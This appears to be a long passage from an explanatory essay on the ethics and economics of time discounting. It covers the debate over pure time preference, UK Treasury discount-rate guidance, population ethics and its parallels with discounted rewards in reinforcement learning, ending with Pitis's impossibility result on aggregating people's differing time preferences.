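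Nordhaus complained that Stern's position came from this British utilitarian tradition. Mogensen replies that prominent opponents of utilitarianism share the position. John Rawls saw no grounds for discounting future wellbeing on the basis of pure time preference. Simon Caney, another critic of utilitarianism, argues that a person's place in time makes them neither more deserving nor less needy, so it is not the kind of fact that should affect what they are entitled to.

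Derek Parfit, first alone and later with the economist Tyler Cowen, compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody proposes that a government should care less about the effects of its actions at some rate per mile. Faraway effects may be harder to predict, and the people affected may be strangers to us, but then the uncertainty or the lack of a relationship is the reason to care less, and we should count it directly. Distance in time is also only roughly correlated with uncertainty, wealth and weaker ties, so a planner who discounts for time itself will get the exceptions wrong. For instance, the planner would discount the harm from radioactive waste that is certain to leak in 300 years as much as the harm from waste that may never leak.

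A constant rate is harder to defend over long periods because it compounds. Ord observes that at 1% a year, Tutankhamun should have valued one day of his own life above the entire lives of everyone alive now. Over some 3,350 years, 1% compounds to a factor of about 290 trillion, which exceeds the roughly 210 trillion days in the lives of 8 billion people who each live 73 years. A defender of pure time preference can avoid this result with a much lower rate or one that falls over time, but then has to explain what determines the rate.

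The philosopher John Broome wrote in 1994 that pure time preference strikes many in his field as "a reprehensible practice". Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, lists some 25 works that reject it, then argues that they are mistaken. Such wide agreement is some evidence that pure time preference is wrong, though Mogensen suspects that philosophers agree partly because they have overlooked an argument they accept elsewhere.

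### How much can the future ask of the present?

The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow both worried that setting δ to zero would require people alive now to sacrifice too much. When saving earns a return, each pound people give up today yields more than a pound later, and there are a great many future people to receive it.

The Ramsey rule shows how large the demand can be. A planner goes on saving until the return on savings, R, equals δ + ηg, so the best growth rate is (R − δ)/η. In the simplest possible economy, all income comes from capital that earns R, and an economy that saves a share s of its income grows at a rate of sR. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

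s = (R − δ)/(ηR).

With a return of 4%, the best share of income to save is as follows.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| η = 2 | 50% | 49% | 31% |
| η = 3 | 33% | 32.5% | 21% |

Partha Dasgupta used a calculation of this kind to criticize Stern, whose δ and η imply saving 97.5%. With a δ of zero and an η of 1, the formula implies that every generation should save everything, so, like the owner who never cashes the fund, no generation ever consumes anything.

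The table also supports a reply, because raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the required saving far more than raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% does. A poor generation that has to save for richer descendants can complain that the planner gives too little weight to inequality, and η sets that weight. The model also exaggerates the required saving, because real economies grow through new technology too, and returns usually fall as capital builds up.

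Parfit gave a more general reply. If we think no generation should have to give up more than a certain amount, we can adopt that limit as a rule without concluding that later people matter less. A discount rate is also a poor substitute for such a limit, since it gives less weight to the claims of later people even when meeting them would require almost no sacrifice from us. A planner who discounts welfare at 1.5% a year would refuse to accept one headache today to prevent 1,700 headaches 500 years from now, even though one headache is clearly not an excessive sacrifice.

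Without discounting, tiny gains that last forever outweigh any finite loss, and raising η doesn't change this. To protect the present generation in such cases, the planner needs Parfit's limit or something like it.

### Partiality to nearer generations

Parents may care more about their own children than about other people's, but few think other children have lower moral status. Mogensen uses this point against Caney. A reason can be agent-relative, meaning it depends on how someone is related to the person they might help. A planner might therefore give later people less weight without holding that their lives are worth less.

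The view Mogensen calls discounting for kinship gives later generations less weight because our ties weaken with each generation. The next generation are our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that are our grandchildren and their cousins. Stern described this as the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". If each generation counted half as much as the one before, and generations were 30 years apart, δ would be about 2.3% a year, well above Nordhaus's figure.

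One of Parfit's two objections is that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. We owe something even to complete strangers, so the weight on distant descendants should level off above zero, whereas a rate of 2.3% a year reduces it to about 1/100,000 of its starting value after 500 years.

His other objection is that partiality makes no difference to whether we may inflict grave harm. Although I may spend my money on my daughter's education instead of a stranger's, I may not poison the stranger to pay for it.

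Mogensen answers this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible, but the reasons against would be much stronger if the person on the side track were your own child. Special ties therefore do affect the morality of harm. This supports his case only in part, because a parent may have an extra reason to protect a child, but that doesn't weaken a stranger's ordinary protection against being killed. With a positive δ, the weight on a death falls with each additional year into the future, with no such minimum.

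Mogensen also points out that large policies change who will be born. If a climate policy leads different couples to meet, then within a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without it. On some accounts of harm, the policy can't harm these people because it hasn't made any of them worse off. Mogensen concludes that anyone who puts special weight on harm will find it hard to apply the idea here, though he does not conclude that these people's suffering stops mattering.

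Mogensen himself raises the further problem that each of us has kin in only a small part of the world. Kinship gives someone in London with no relatives in Lagos no reason to prefer a stranger living in Lagos today to one living there in a century. He proposes treating decisions such as climate policy as decisions of humanity as a whole. The next generation are then humanity's children, and later generations are its more distant descendants. He thinks this removes most of the difficulty.

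But a collective tie may not weaken in the same way as an individual one. A child gets half its genes from each of two parents, a grandchild a quarter from each of four grandparents, and a great-grandchild an eighth from each of eight. If kinship were a matter of shared genes, and humanity's concern were the sum of its members' ties, people in every later generation would be equally closely related to the present one. Mogensen uses "kinship" for whatever family relationships justify partiality, and does not rest his case on genes. He therefore needs a relationship between generations that weakens even when individual ties are added together.

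### Nearness in time as a relation of its own

Lloyd also defends favouring people who live sooner, but thinks kinship is the wrong basis for a claim about time. Mogensen uses distance in time as a stand-in for distance in the family, and the two don't always match. Grandchildren born in 2030 and 2060 are equally close kin to their grandparent, yet a positive δ gives more weight to the welfare of the older one. Lloyd leaves a detailed criticism of the kinship argument for later work.

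Lloyd calls his own view Robust Temporalism. It holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines a woman shut in a bunker with two missiles who can disarm only one. The smaller missile will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of one town in five days, and the larger will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should disarm the smaller missile.

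Anyone with a δ above about 0.26% a year would agree with them and save the smaller town. At 0.5%, the 6,000 later deaths count as about 4,230 earlier ones, and at 0.1% as about 5,600. Someone using Stern's figure would save the larger town, and someone using Nordhaus's would save the smaller.

Informal answers from a philosopher's acquaintances are weak evidence, and people may find it hard to believe that the later deaths are certain, since in seventy years somebody might evacuate the town or find a way to stop the missile. Lloyd is more concerned with the objection that people give these answers because they fail to imagine the later deaths vividly. Experiments find that people imagine their own future pains as milder than present ones. But 5,000 strangers today are hardly easier to imagine than 6,000 strangers in seventy years, particularly if we assume the two towns are otherwise alike.

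Lloyd compares nearness in time to ties of family, friendship and nationality, which many philosophers believe create special obligations. But friends share a history and family members depend on each other, while the woman in the bunker has no dealings with either town. A critic can accept all of these special obligations and still ask why being alive at the same time would create another.

Lloyd's view also does not fit easily with a discount rate, because a discounted sum of welfare normally measures how good an outcome is, and Lloyd's claim is about what people ought to do. Lloyd does not say that an earlier death is a worse event than a later one. Mogensen reports a reply from the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, who argues that economists can keep Ramsey's mathematics without his utilitarian reading of it and use the weights to express what we ought to do.

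Lloyd, too, rejects a constant rate, and holds that discounting is plausible only if the weight on later welfare levels off above zero. Such a weight leads to the changes of mind that Strotz described. Suppose that the weight after t years is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.97^t, and a planner can save 100 people in year 200 or 120 people in year 220. Today the planner prefers to save the 120, because both weights are close to 0.2. In year 200, the 100 people have full weight, but the 120 are still 20 years away and count as only about 76, so the planner switches to saving the 100. Lloyd argues that this inconsistency is not a sufficient reason to reject the view.

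### What people actually prefer

A government accountable to its citizens might infer δ from their behaviour instead of from moral philosophy. Nordhaus chose his parameters so that his model matched market returns on investment, and he objected to Stern imposing an ethical theory that the public may not share.

However, we can infer at most r from market returns, and many combinations of δ and η produce the same r. With growth of 2%, r is 5.5% if δ is 1.5% and η is 2, but also if δ is 0.1% and η is 2.7. Investors' behaviour also reflects impatience about their own lives, and the people who will live in a century do not trade in today's markets.

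Lloyd cites two survey studies on whether personal impatience is correlated with attitudes to public policy. Jacobs and Matthews found that people who were more impatient in their own affairs discounted less in public policy. Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation between personal impatience and support for four policies with long-run benefits. If these results are correct, market returns are a bad guide to what citizens think their government should do for later generations.

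When people are asked directly, their answers depend on the question. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Given a choice between saving 300 lives in this generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80% chose the second option. Critics of pure time preference often cite both results.

Other answers in the same study suggest the opposite. Respondents were asked how many lives a programme must save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a rate of about 1.2% a year. Respondents also chose between a programme that saves 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, and one that saves 100 now and 50 in 25 years. A narrow majority, 54%, chose the second, although it saves ten fewer lives. Someone who takes the figures at face value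 should choose the second programme only if their δ is above about 0.8% a year.

Lloyd reads the study as supporting time discounting on balance. He notes that calling two deaths equally bad is compatible with a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, and that a preference for equality could explain why people spread the lives saved over time. Frederick was cautious about the answers that favoured earlier lives. Asking people to trade lives now against lives later may suggest that they should discount, and they may doubt that the later lives would be saved.

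Even a reliable survey would show only what people prefer, and a majority can be wrong about what it owes to people outside it. A government might follow the survey anyway, believing it has no authority to do otherwise. That argument concerns the proper role of government and doesn't make later welfare less valuable.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern agreed with Ramsey that pure time preference is indefensible, but he set δ at 0.1% to account for the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct for reasons unconnected with the policy. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that people will still exist in 100 years and a 61% chance that they will in 500, so a headache 500 years away has a weight of 0.61. As with the robot that may break down, the discount reflects the probability of survival rather than pure time preference, even though it enters Stern's formula as δ.

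HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for officials who assess public projects, separates the two, giving 0.5% for pure time preference and another 1% for catastrophic risk. If the 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. According to Freeman and Groom, the figure combines the risks of extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommend keeping the 1% but redefining it as an adjustment for the fact that most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well, which is when people need the benefits least.

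### What experts and governments choose

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts, chosen because they had published on social discounting. They asked for each part of the Ramsey rule separately and for the overall rate. The most common answer for δ was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 1.1%. The median overall risk-free rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. Most did not get their overall rate by simply applying the Ramsey rule to their own figures. People who disagree about the ethics can evidently accept similar rates for policy.

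The United States has mostly based its discount rates on market returns, without a separate figure for δ. Guidance from 2003 told agencies to use 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on private investment. The Biden administration replaced these rates with 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. At 3%, $1 million in 100 years counts as about $52,000 today, and at 7% it counts as about $1,150.

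The UK builds its discount rate from the Ramsey rule, so the ethical part is visible. Until late 2026 the headline rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growing wealth. For effects more than 30 years ahead, the rate fell in stages to allow for uncertainty about the figures.

The Treasury discounted health at a separate rate of 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as incomes rise. This rate left out the wealth term, and a third of it was pure time preference. The Treasury also accepted Stern's view that pure time preference is indefensible when a project irreversibly transfers a great deal of wealth from the future to the present. For any project lasting more than 50 years, it had officials repeat the calculation without pure time preference (δ) and explain the difference.

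HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that the discount rate should be reviewed so that projects with long-term benefits are assessed fairly. The Treasury then commissioned Freeman and Groom to carry out the review. In a submission to them, the research centre CETEx asked for a δ of zero, arguing that any higher value favours present generations, which is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, relying on expert opinion and the best evidence they had. They acknowledged that some approaches to welfare require a δ of zero and that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce.

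| | Guidance of February 2026 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | 2% |
| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate, first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |
| Years 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% |
| Years 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Value today of 1 million in 100 years | 50,800 | 77,800 |

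Their parameters give a risk-free rate of 1.875%, which they raised to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, their own survey and other countries' guidance.

Freeman and Groom also recommend dropping the separate test that sets δ to zero. Officials would instead report the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that ministers can openly discuss fairness between generations. Ministers could then see who gains and who loses, but would no longer have a figure for how much of the result depends on pure time preference.

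The Treasury published its response to the Green Book discount rate review on 28 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). On 5 November the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, announced that the Chancellor had confirmed the 3% headline rate in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years.

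Under the old guidance, removing δ raised the present value of 1 million received in 100 years from 50,800 to 77,400. Freeman and Groom's schedule gives almost exactly the same figure with δ still at 0.5%, mainly because they expect slower growth and allow for economic disasters. Someone who wants later generations to count for more would get nearly the same valuation from either change.

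## How does discounting bear on how many lives there will be?

A discount rate determines how much the welfare of a person living in 2300 counts, but not whether it is a loss if that person never exists. Large policies can change how many people will live. Severe climate change, for instance, might leave the earth able to support far fewer people. In *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, Asheim and Zuber (2014) ask how planners should count the lives that would never begin.

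### Total, average and critical-level views

Theories of population usually set the scale of welfare so that zero is the neutral level, above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. On the total view, the best population has the highest sum of welfare, and on the average view it has the highest average. On a critical-level view, as Thornley describes it, we subtract the same positive number, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up. An extra life then improves a population only if its welfare is above the critical level.

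Suppose one population has 10 billion people at a welfare of 80 and another has 20 billion at 50. The second has the higher total (1,000 billion against 800 billion) and the first has the higher average. If we subtract a critical level of 25 from each person's welfare before adding, the first is better, by 550 billion to 500 billion.

To apply these views to the whole future, Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, measures its value as the area under a curve:

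V = ∫ v(t) dt, from now until humanity ends.

Here v(t) is the value of humanity per year at time t. On the total view, v(t) is the number of people alive, N(t), times their average welfare that year, w(t). On a critical-level view with a level of k per year of life, v(t) is N(t) · (w(t) − k). The formula also fits a version of the average view that adds up each year's average welfare, but not one that averages welfare over everyone who ever lives, because each year's contribution then depends on all the other years.

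Ord doesn't discount welfare, and he avoids infinite totals by assuming that humanity ends at some date. If we add a discount weight D(t) to the total view, the formula becomes

V = ∫ D(t) · N(t) · w(t) dt.

The discount rate determines D, and the population view determines how N and w enter the sum. The table shows their separate effects on the values of two plans. In the short plan, a constant population has w = 10 a year for 200 years and then dies out. In the long plan, a population of the same size has w = 6 a year for 2,000 years. Each cell gives the value of the short plan and then the long one, divided by the number of people alive at any one time.

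| | No discounting | 0.1% a year | 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2,000 or **12,000** | 1,813 or **5,188** | **633** or 400 |
| Critical level of 5 | 1,000 or **2,000** | **906** or 865 | **317** or 67 |
| Average over all lives | **10** or 6 | **10** or 6 | **10** or 6 |

A planner may choose the short plan because they discount heavily, or because they hold the average view, even if they don't discount at all. Someone who objects to the choice needs to know which reason led to it.

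Discounting also has no effect on a choice between populations that live at the same time. Say the next century could have either 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each or 30 billion with a welfare of 4 each. Discounting multiplies both totals by the same number, so the larger population has the higher total at every discount rate.

Climate economists often combine the total view with a substantial discount rate. *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy* describes one such model, RICE, which maximises the sum of wellbeing, discounted by default at a rate of pure time preference of 1.5% a year. At that rate, losing 10 billion lives 500 years from now counts as much as losing about 6 million today. Asheim and Zuber observe that such models give little weight to the lives that climate change would prevent, since most of the loss comes in the far future.

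Discounting can even favour a shorter future when the only gain is that later stages arrive sooner. Ord considers what happens if humanity reaches every later stage of its history a year sooner. If its end also comes a year sooner, the undiscounted total falls by one year's value at today's level. Suppose humanity's value is 1 a year for 50 years and 3 a year from then until year 1,000. Bringing everything forward by a year lowers the undiscounted total from 2,900 to 2,899. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it raises the total from 129.7 to 130.6, because the better period starts sooner and the lost year at the end has almost no weight. If something outside human control instead fixes the end at year 1,000, the undiscounted total also rises, to 2,902.

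### Average reward and average welfare

An agent that maximises its gain, the long-run average reward per step, resembles a planner who maximises average welfare. Both maximise an average, so neither values additional steps or lives for their number alone. The resemblance is only formal, and it no longer holds when the future might end.

Greaves and Ord write that humanity's continuation is extremely important on the total view and a matter of relative indifference on the average view. Continuation matters a great deal to an average-reward agent, which averages over time rather than over lives. If we model extinction as a reward of 0 for ever, 200 years at 10 followed by extinction has a gain (long-run average reward) of 0, while living at 6 for ever has a gain of 6, so the agent chooses survival. A planner who averages over lives would choose the 200 good years.

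The agent also divides total reward by the number of steps, while the planner divides total welfare by the number of people. Suppose each reward is the total welfare of everyone alive at that step. Ten people with a welfare of 5 each give a reward of 50, and thirty people with a welfare of 2 each give 60, so the agent prefers the thirty, although their average welfare is lower. The two measures rank endless futures the same way if the population is the same size at every step and lifetimes don't vary, because the number of people is then proportional to the number of steps.

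The average view may imply less indifference about extinction than it first appears to, because the average includes people who have already lived. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average of 4. Adding 10 billion people at 5 raises the average to 4.09, and adding 30 billion at 4.5 raises it to 4.12, so the larger group is the better addition even though its own average is lower. With so many past lives included, the average view works almost like a critical-level view with a level of 4, and it favours a long future if later lives will be better than past ones. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that many views which don't simply add up lives come to agree with some additive view when the unaffected population is large enough.

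### The oyster and the Repugnant Conclusion

An agent that doesn't discount future rewards prefers a long enough run of tiny rewards to any finite run of large ones. Philosophers have long debated the same tradeoff within a single life. In BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*, a soul waiting to be born must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster with only mild pleasures. The choice becomes difficult if the oyster can live as long as it likes.

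*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post, gives Haydn 100,000 units of welfare a day for 77 years and the oyster 0.1 a day (*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*). Without discounting, the oyster's total overtakes Haydn's after 77 million years. The post argues from three principles that a long enough oyster life really is better:

1. Making every day of a life better and adding further good days at the end improves the life.
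2. A life is better than another if its average and total welfare are both a million times higher and its welfare is more evenly spread.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

By the first principle, Haydn's life would improve if each day were slightly better and a vast number of barely pleasant days followed. By the second, a long enough oyster life is better than this extended life, whose average wellbeing per day is now tiny. By the third, that oyster life is also better than Haydn's original life.

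Discounting blocks the argument at the second principle, since a higher undiscounted total can have a lower discounted value. An endless life at ε per step is worth at most ε/(1−γ), and T steps at R are worth R(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). The endless life is therefore better only if

ε > R(1 − γ^T).

With the post's numbers, this requires an annual discount rate below about one in 77 million. At 1% a year, the oyster's eternity is worth less than one hour of Haydn's life. But discounting doesn't explain well what is wrong with the trade, if anything is. People who would rather be Haydn usually think his life contains something the oyster's lacks, while discounting only makes the oyster's later pleasures count for less than its earlier ones.

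Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, raises the corresponding problem for populations. He describes a series of populations, A to Z, each with more people than the last and a lower quality of life, but more total wellbeing. Z is the best on the total view, though it is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, perhaps because they are painless but drab. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit (2016) compares Z to a heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each, which can hold more milk than a smaller number of full bottles. He tries to avoid the conclusion by defending a form of lexical superiority, on which no quantity of some lesser goods can outweigh enough of the best ones.

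Philosophers already treat long lives and large populations as related problems. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* lists a 1927 passage by J. M. E. McTaggart, the source of the long-lived oyster, among the early statements of the Repugnant Conclusion. Extending the comparison from the oyster to an agent's rewards relies on a formal parallel.

The cap of ε/(1−γ) applies only to lives spread out over time. If everyone in Z lives in the same century, they share one discount weight, so ten billion people at 100 have a lower total than a little over 10 trillion people at 0.1, whatever the discount rate.

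Discounting makes it easier for a large population of drab lives to outweigh a smaller population of excellent ones if the drab lives come first. At 1% a year, 10 billion excellent lives a century from now keep about 37% of their weight, so fewer than 4 trillion drab lives today would outweigh them.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can add the same number c to every reward. In a continuing task, this adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, so the agent's choices stay the same. In an episodic task that ends after T steps, the addition is

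c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

which depends on how long the episode lasts. If c is positive, the agent has a new reason to prolong the episode, and if c is negative, it has a reason to end it.

An agent in a maze has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can reach a goal on the fifth step for a reward of 10, leave through a trapdoor on the first step for no reward, or wander forever for no reward. The table shows the agent's return from each option.

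| Constant added | Goal | Trapdoor | Wandering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| +2 | 14.8 | 2 | 20 | Wandering |
| −3 | −5.7 | −3 | −30 | Trapdoor |

The agent heads for the goal only if c, the constant added to every reward, is between about −2.1 and 1.1. If a designer adds 2 to encourage the agent, it never finishes, and if the designer subtracts 3 to hurry it up, it gives up immediately.

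The critical level plays a similar role in population ethics, though the similarity is again only formal. If two futures contain the same number of people, subtracting a critical level k from each person's welfare lowers both totals equally, so their ranking stays the same. If the numbers differ, the choice of k can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example of a population living at 6 a year for 2,000 years, a critical level of 5 makes each year worth 1, so every extra year raises the total. With a level of 7, each year is worth −1, and the total is higher if the population dies out sooner.

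Whether continuing an episode or adding a life counts as better depends on the value of the alternative. An ended episode earns 0, so a designer who gives a step a positive reward treats taking it as better than having finished. Likewise, someone who gives a life a positive value treats it as better than its absence.

A designer may choose whatever c makes the agent behave well, but a philosopher can't move the neutral level merely to get a convenient answer, because it is supposed to mark which lives are worth living. Critical-level views keep the neutral level fixed and count adding a person as good only if that person's welfare is above a higher, critical level. This has unwelcome results too. With a critical level of 5, a billion people in torment at −50 have a value of −55 billion, while sixty billion people at 4, whose lives are all worth living, have a value of −60 billion and so count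 as worse.

Asheim and Zuber define the Very Sadistic Conclusion as the claim that, for any population of terrible lives, some large enough population of good lives is worse. They show that every critical-level view of this kind leads to either the Very Sadistic Conclusion or the Repugnant Conclusion. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* likewise finds that such views can't avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

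### People or times

A reward stream has one entry for each step and doesn't record whose welfare the entry represents. An agent whose reward is everyone's total welfare at each step therefore adds up welfare step by step rather than person by person. Both methods give the same total in a finite world, but they may not in an infinite one.

The conflict appears in the earlier example of people who live for one bad year and then one good one, which Jonsson adapted from a 1995 paper by the philosopher James Cain. Every yearly total is negative, but every lifetime total is positive. That world is therefore worse year by year, and better life by life, than one in which everyone's welfare is always zero. The Pareto principle supports either ranking, depending on whether we apply it to times or to people.

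Discounting by date can produce a similar conflict within a single finite life. Suppose a person has welfare of −1 a year for 40 years and then 2 a year for another 40. Without discounting, the life is worth 40. At any annual rate above about 1.7%, welfare in the second half gets less than half the weight of welfare in the first, and the life's total value is negative. A planner who applied such a rate to the total view would count preventing the life as a benefit, even if the person was glad to have lived it.

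Many philosophers conclude that people matter rather than times, but comparing people is difficult too. Jonsson discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Amanda Askell in which a freezer holds an endless supply of fertilised eggs. An island has room for one person at a time, and conditions there alternate between poor (1) and good (2).

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
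| Welfare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First order of eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Second order of eggs | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

In the second order, the person from egg 1 gets a good life instead of a poor one, and everyone else is as well off as before. By the Pareto principle for people, the second order is better, although conditions on the island are the same in both. Jonsson takes this as support for his proposal to match people across futures by date of birth. A reward stream with one life per step fits this approach. If lives overlap, a designer would need to credit each person's lifetime welfare to their date of birth, which an ordinary running total of welfare doesn't do.

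### Discounting by rank instead of date

Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, keep the mathematics of discounting but apply it to how well off generations are. They arrange the generations from worst off to best off and multiply the rth one's utility by β^(r−1), where β is a number between 0 and 1:

W = u(worst off) + βu(second worst off) + β²u(third worst off) + …

The whole sum is also multiplied by 1−β, which doesn't affect any ranking. The table compares the two kinds of discounting for three generations, with a discount factor of 0.9 and utility equal to welfare.

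| Welfare in order of date | Discounted by date | Discounted by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 56.1 | 52.3 |

When welfare rises over time, discounting by date and discounting by rank agree, because the earliest generation is also the worst off. When welfare falls, discounting by date gives the last and poorest generation the least weight, while discounting by rank gives it the most. The social discount rate is then negative. Zuber and Asheim apply this to the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Stronger aversion to inequality supports Nordhaus's gradual cuts in emissions if later generations will be richer despite climate change, but strong action now if climate change will leave them poorer.

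The criterion satisfies full anonymity, so even infinite reorderings make no difference. It avoids the impossibility theorems by restricting strong Pareto to streams that can be rearranged so that welfare never falls. The stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … isn't one of them, because infinitely many 0s would have to come before the 1. Zuber and Asheim extend the criterion to such streams, but the extended criterion is guaranteed to respond to a generation's gain only if finitely many other generations are worse off.

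Their other conditions resemble Koopmans's postulates, restricted to streams in which welfare never falls. Someone may think that 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, … is better than 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, … and still deny that 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, … is better than 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …, because in the second pair the gain from 2 to 4 goes to a generation that becomes the best off. Koopmans's independence condition rules out this pattern of judgements. Dropping the condition makes computation harder, because the weight on today's reward then depends on every later reward and the ordinary Bellman update no longer works.

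Asheim and Zuber later applied the idea to individuals, so that it could also compare populations of different sizes. They rank people by lifetime welfare, subtract the utility of a critical level from each person's utility, and then apply the weights. If the critical level is zero and utility equals welfare, any number of people at ε are together worth no more than ε/(1−β). Time discounting puts the same cap on the value of the oyster's life, but here the cap applies to adding people rather than time steps, so it holds even for people who live at the same time. No number of drab lives can outweigh a large enough population of excellent ones. The cap also limits how bad it can be to add good lives below a positive critical level, so the criterion avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

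A sensible β is harder to find for a large population. At β = 0.99, the worst-off 459 people have 99% of the total weight, even if 8 billion are alive. For the person in the middle of those 8 billion to have half the weight of the worst off, β must be within about 2 ten-billionths of 1. The cap still works at that value, since ten billion people at 100 are worth about 475 billion, while no number of people at 0.1 can be worth more than about 0.6 billion.

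Adding a life worth living can also make a population worse on this criterion. At β = 0.8, a population of one person with welfare 10 has a value of 10. Adding a second person with welfare 1, with no effect on the first, lowers the value to 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, because the better-off person moves to a rank with less weight. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this result and point out that adding people with very low welfare may increase inequality.

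## Whose discount rate should an agent use when the people it serves disagree?

A discounted sum normally uses one discount factor for everybody, but people differ in how much they discount. An agent that works for several people could calculate each plan's value to each person, using that person's own discount rate, and add up the results. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which this method fails badly, even though each person discounts consistently.

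### The Procrastinator's Peril

In Pitis's example, the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about play today. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
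|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Tomorrow's discounted values are 0.25 and 0.27, and work is further ahead on later days because its weight falls more slowly. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow on.

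The next day, the agent repeats the calculation. Play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It does this every day, forever, and so follows the plan worth 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

Work and play could also be the wishes of two people. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have no particular reason to discount at the same rate.

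### Why no combined discount factor works

Pitis proves that the trouble goes beyond this example. He asks for a way of combining preferences that meets four conditions:

- Expected utility: each person's ranking and the combined ranking obey the standard axioms for choice under risk.
- Time consistency: all these rankings are also time consistent, as in Pitis's 2019 axioms for a single agent.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined ranking.
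- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any individual preferences that meet the first two conditions.

No method meets all four conditions if every person's preferences also affect the result and the agent can choose among at least three different policies.

The proof starts from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under expected utility and Pareto indifference, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. For two people, the weighted sum is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

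Now compare two plans for tomorrow onwards. As measured tomorrow, the first plan is better than the second by d₁ for person 1 and by d₂ for person 2. As measured today, today's reward cancels out and the differences are γ₁d₁ and γ₂d₂. Adding them up with the weights gives the combined difference today. By time consistency, this must equal the combined difference tomorrow multiplied by some combined discount factor γ, so

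w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ = γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

If person 1 is indifferent between the two plans and person 2 is not, d₁ is 0 and the equation reduces to γ = γ₂. Likewise, γ = γ₁ if only person 2 is indifferent. Plans of both kinds exist because individual preferences may take any form. For instance, we can mix a plan that person 1 prefers to a third plan with one that person 1 likes less than the third, in proportions that leave person 1 indifferent between the mixture and the third plan while person 2 still prefers one of them. So γ₁ = γ₂, which contradicts the assumption that people may discount at different rates.

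The Procrastinator's Peril is a numerical example of the same clash. Playing instead of working on the second day lowers the total by 0.02 as measured on the first day but raises it by 0.2 as measured on the second, and no positive discount factor can turn that gain into a loss.

Pitis points out that the conflict would disappear if there were one correct rate of time preference and the agent applied it to everyone, whatever rates they express. He leaves open whether such a rate exists. If the opponents of pure time preference are right, zero is a candidate, but an agent that used it would overrule the people it works for.

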